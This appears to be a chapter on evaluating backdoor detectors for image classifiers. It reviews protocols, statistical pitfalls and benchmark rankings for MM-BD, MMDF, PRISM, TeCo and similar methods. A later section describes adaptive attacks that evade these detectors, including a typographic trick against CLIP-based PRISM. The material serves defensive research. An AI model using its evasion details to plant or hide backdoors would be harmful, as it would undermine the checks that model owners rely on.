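*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most tests used simple, visible patches, and few included clean-label attacks. Almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence.

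### An evaluation protocol

These steps stop knowledge of the test triggers from influencing the detector's settings.

1. Choose the false rejection rate, the detector's settings and the list of attacks, and write them down.
2. Train at least ten networks for each attack, with different starting weights, trigger patterns and target classes. Train at least ten more without a backdoor.
3. Measure each network's clean accuracy and attack success rate without the detector.
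4. Keep some kinds of trigger out of the detector's development and use them only in the final test. A warp, a faint global pattern and a patch with a single source class are good candidates.
5. Set the threshold for each network from clean images alone, and repeat this with different random draws of clean images.
6. Run the detector on new clean images and on triggered ones. For every network, report the measured false rejection rate, the miss rate at that threshold and the time per image.

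Step 3 matters because a failed attack leaves nothing to detect. In the GTSRB comparison by Xu and colleagues, the clean-image attack FLIP fooled the undefended classifier on only 38.8% of triggered images. Including FLIP in an average makes every defence look better.

An owner who has one downloaded network and a few clean images can measure the false rejection rate on that network. The owner has to estimate the miss rate on stand-in networks trained on a similar public dataset, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the stand-ins resemble the owner's network. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides code for 20 attacks, along with trained networks to download.

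### How each omission flatters a result

A detector tested on too few networks can easily get a perfect score by luck. The table shows the lowest true detection rate at which a detector would still have a one in twenty chance of catching every backdoored network in the test.

| Networks tested, all detected | True detection rate could be as low as (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 10 | 74 |
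| 30 | 90 |
| 59 | 95 |

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on an attack that combines several triggers, using one network at each of three poisoning rates. MM-BD detected the attack in all three networks, which by this table is compatible with a true detection rate of 37%. Testing on too few networks is also a problem for test-time detectors. If MMDF fails on one GTSRB network in five, as its chessboard results suggest, a test on a single network has an 80% chance of missing the failure.

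Testing a detector only on attacked networks hides the false alarms that owners of clean classifiers would face. PRISM's main comparisons cover 11 attacks but no unattacked classifier. Its false rejection rate varied widely between attacks, so its rate on a clean classifier can't be inferred from these results. MM-BD was tested on both kinds of network using point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. It detected seven of ten backdoored networks but wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones.

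Tests on familiar triggers favour a detector whose assumptions match those triggers. Beatrix, for example, is a test-time detector that compares an image's features with those of clean images. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that Beatrix caught 87.3% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 5% when the trigger combined features from two classes. Beatrix could not stop the paper's own attack, a "horizontal" backdoor that doesn't depend on the image's class.

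If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the triggered images, even a useless detector appears to work. Suppose its scores are unrelated to the trigger, and the test has 50 clean and 50 triggered images. The threshold that performs best on those images classifies about 56% of them correctly on average, instead of 50%. With ten images of each kind, the figure is 62%. The published error rates for TeCo and the accuracy of DistScan both depend on thresholds chosen this way.

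Reporting only AUROC can hide the fact that a detector's threshold misses most triggers. In tests by Le and colleagues, IBD-PSC, the detector that amplifies signals inside the network, had an AUROC of 0.912 but an F1 score of 0.361 against a blended trigger on GTSRB. Assuming it flagged almost no clean images, that F1 score means it caught about 22% of the triggered ones. Against a blended attack designed to resist detection, its AUROC was 0.864 and its F1 score was 0.094, which under the same assumption means it caught about 5%.

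### How rankings change with the test

Comparisons are fairer when every method is tested against the same attacks in the same code. Wu and colleagues tested 20 attacks against 32 defences, using four datasets, four network architectures and five poisoning rates. They ran 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations, or 22%. The defences include STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, but not MM-BD, MMDF or PRISM. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings, so the benchmark favours methods that are simple to run.

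Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with five attacks and four architectures, including a vision transformer. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, some defences did much worse than in their published results.

Detailed results from 2025 and 2026 show how these changes affect rankings. The studies below also introduce their own detectors, so only their tests of other groups' methods are independent.

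Detectors can rank differently on different datasets. In the tests by Le and colleagues, IBD-PSC had a higher average AUROC than TED on CIFAR-10, and SCALE-UP had a higher one than STRIP. Both orders reversed on GTSRB. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, TeCo had the third-lowest attack success rate of eight earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and the highest on GTSRB. That comparison also changed the poisoning rate, from 5% to 1% for most attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

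TeCo's threshold may explain part of its fall. On four of the 11 GTSRB attacks, TeCo left clean accuracy unchanged and changed attack success by at most 0.3 percentage points, so it must have flagged almost nothing. Its scores might still have separated clean from triggered images at a lower threshold, so the ranking partly reflects how the thresholds were set rather than how well the detectors work.

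The choice of attacks can change how detectors compare. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC had the best AUROC of the five detectors on five of nine attacks, but TED++ had a clearly higher average. Without SSDT and TaCT, the two attacks with restricted source classes, the averages are 0.953 for IBD-PSC and 0.957 for TED++, so the lead of TED++ comes almost entirely from those two attacks.

*Poisoning rate.* PRISM's average attack success rate on GTSRB stayed close to 4% as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%, but individual attacks changed a great deal:

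| Attack on GTSRB | Success with 1% poisoned (%) | With 5% (%) | With 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 0.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| SSBA (nearly invisible, input-specific) | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

A test at 1% would suggest that SSBA is the greater threat to PRISM, while a test at 10% would point to the warp.

Architecture gets less attention. Le and colleagues used only ResNet-18, as did Wang and colleagues in their main tests of MMDF. STRIP's poor results on ResNet-18 show why other architectures are worth testing.

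Against the warping attack on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUROC of 0.965 with five clean images per class, and TED++ had 0.917. With 20 per class, TED fell to 0.866 and TED++ rose to 0.952. More clean images should not make TED worse, so other differences between the runs probably affected its score. If each test used 50 clean and 50 triggered images, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of a few hundredths on one attack would be weak evidence that one detector is better.

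### Attacks designed against the detectors

The developers of MM-BD, MMDF and PRISM each tried to defeat their own method with adaptive attacks.

| Target and attack | What the attacker needs | Result | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD, basic attack | control of training | undetected at the strongest setting | lower attack success and clean accuracy, 62 minutes per pass through the training data |
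| MM-BD, stronger attack | control of training | undetected (p = 0.34), with 96.04% attack success | clean accuracy of 88.75%, 642 minutes per pass |
| MMDF, strongest setting | control of training and the defender's clean images | 2.28% attack success | clean accuracy of 77.77% before any defence |
| PRISM, written class name | knowledge of the class names | attack success rises from 1.3% to 15.6% | visible text on the image |
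| PRISM, manipulated stream | control of many incoming images | attack success below 20% | large numbers of triggered images |

The stronger attack defeats the MM-BD test in a manageable amount of time. One pass through the data takes 642 minutes, which is slow compared with ordinary training, where Wang and colleagues completed 60 passes in 35 minutes. But that is still less than 11 hours, and the attacker does this work only once, before delivering the network. The time grows with the number of classes, so the attack would take longer on a dataset such as TinyImageNet.

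A buyer with no clean network for comparison is also unlikely to detect the attack from a clean accuracy of 88.75%. The p-value comes from a single network, but one success shows that an attacker can pass the test.

Other defences may still work against a backdoor that MM-BD misses. MM-BM, the repair method that caps activations, reduced the success rate of the basic adaptive attacks to 2.3% on average, with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. This is another reason to keep other defences running after a classifier passes MM-BD.

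To test MMDF, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full control of training and the same clean images as the defender, and used a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. In each successive row below, training pushes the network harder to keep the trigger's activations under the caps.

| Clean accuracy without a defence (%) | Attack success with the caps alone (%) | Attack success with MMDF (%) |
|---|---|---|
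| 90.03 | 2.48 | 0.13 |
| 88.68 | 15.76 | 0.30 |
| 82.33 | 39.40 | 5.57 |
| 77.77 | 53.08 | 2.28 |

The highest success rate against MMDF, 5.57%, came at the second-strongest setting, where clean accuracy was 82.33%. A buyer could well reject the network from either this setting or the strongest one for its low accuracy.

The attack increasingly defeated the caps, but it did not directly target the size of the fall in margin, which MMDF also tests. The attacker also added the trigger to a copy of every training image outside the target class. By the overfitting argument, this much repetition could enlarge the trigger's margin and help the defender. An attack might do better if it poisoned fewer images, used a fainter trigger or directly targeted the fall in margin.

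To test PRISM, Xu and colleagues wrote the name of the target class on each image, which misleads CLIP because CLIP has learned to associate written words with what they describe. CLIP alone then chose the target class 60.1% of the time, up from 0.2%. With PRISM, the rate was 15.6%, probably because PRISM still uses its visual prototypes to compare the picture with earlier images of the class. This attack requires no access to CLIP, but the text took up about a fifth of the image's height, so a person would see it.

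A success rate of 15.6% is more serious if the attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 82%.

Three other attacks were designed to corrupt PRISM's running statistics by filling over 90% of the stream with triggered images, sending them in waves or inserting them from the start. The attack success rate stayed below 20% in all three, and clean accuracy fell by less than five points. But a lower success rate can still mean more successful images. In a separate GTSRB test with 200 clean images, 18% of 1,000 triggered images succeeded (about 180), compared with 8.3% of 10,000 (about 830). Limiting how many images one user can send would reduce this threat.

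In this adaptive test, Xu and colleagues excluded triggers that contain visual features of the target class, arguing that such features change what the image actually depicts. But these triggers are an obvious way to mislead an outside model, as the half-and-half blends described earlier showed.

### Why surviving the developers' own attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a detector may survive testing only because the attack was badly designed. The testers may have targeted the wrong part of the detector, tried too few settings or stopped too early. Developers also have little reason to spend months trying to defeat their own method, but an attacker might spend that long.

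In the MMDF results, the attack's success rate fell from 5.57% to 2.28% as the pressure on the activations increased, which may be a warning sign. More pressure should have raised a well-tuned attack's success rate until the damage to the network became too great. The fall might reflect that damage, chance variation or poor tuning. Repeating each setting on several networks would help distinguish these explanations.

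Tests by other groups are stronger evidence, but few target a particular detector. No outside group appears to have published an attack designed to defeat MMDF or PRISM. MM-BD's large drop in the later test by Yu and colleagues came from attacks not designed to evade it, which suggests that independent replication is as important as adaptive attacks.

Attacks designed to evade a whole family of defences are also useful tests. Ada-Blend, the blended attack mentioned above, is designed to make the internal features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. Le and colleagues report that, with five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC against it was only 0.623, while STRIP, which uses predictions instead of features, scored 0.910. An attack that hides one signal can leave another intact, so a defender should test a second detector on the attacks that defeat the main one.

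Having different people build and test a detector reduces the conflict of interest. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had dedicated test and evaluation teams from the standards institute NIST, Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). A model's owner can do this on a small scale by asking a colleague to train the backdoored test models and keep the triggers secret until the owner has fixed the detection threshold.

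### Symptoms and likely causes

The pattern of errors often helps narrow down what has gone wrong. But many patterns can have either a harmless or a malicious cause, so it is worth looking at the images before changing the threshold.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags concentrate in one clean class | unusually varied scores, a strong natural feature, or clean images of a new kind | the flagged images beside their labels, and the rate for that class in the clean set |
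| Rejections rise after a camera change | a shift in clean scores | the spread of all p-values, then a new threshold from images taken with the new camera |
| Rejections rise but ordinary scores stay the same | use of a trigger, or a few unusual clean images | flags by predicted class and by sender |
| New clean images exceed the intended false rejection rate | the same images used for fitting and for the threshold, or a long tail | the rate with separate clean sets, and the Gaussian threshold against the conformal one |
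| The detector never flags anything | too few clean images, tied scores, or a threshold outside the possible range | the smallest possible p-value and the range of scores |
| AUROC is high but many triggers pass | high-scoring clean images, or a badly set threshold | the miss rate at the working threshold, and the clean images with the highest scores |
| Results differ widely between networks | an attack that failed in some networks, or real variation in the detector | attack success without the detector, then more networks |
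| Misses rise after an update of the clean set | triggered images in the new set | the highest-scoring new images, and the miss rate with the old set |
| MM-BD flags a class that is very common in the training data | class imbalance, or a backdoor into that class | accuracy on the rare classes |
| PRISM rejects most images of one class | a class name that CLIP doesn't understand, or poor early prototypes | CLIP's scores on trusted images of that class |
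| Errors change after compression of the network | different logits, or a backdoor that compression activates | the threshold and the test attacks on the compressed network |
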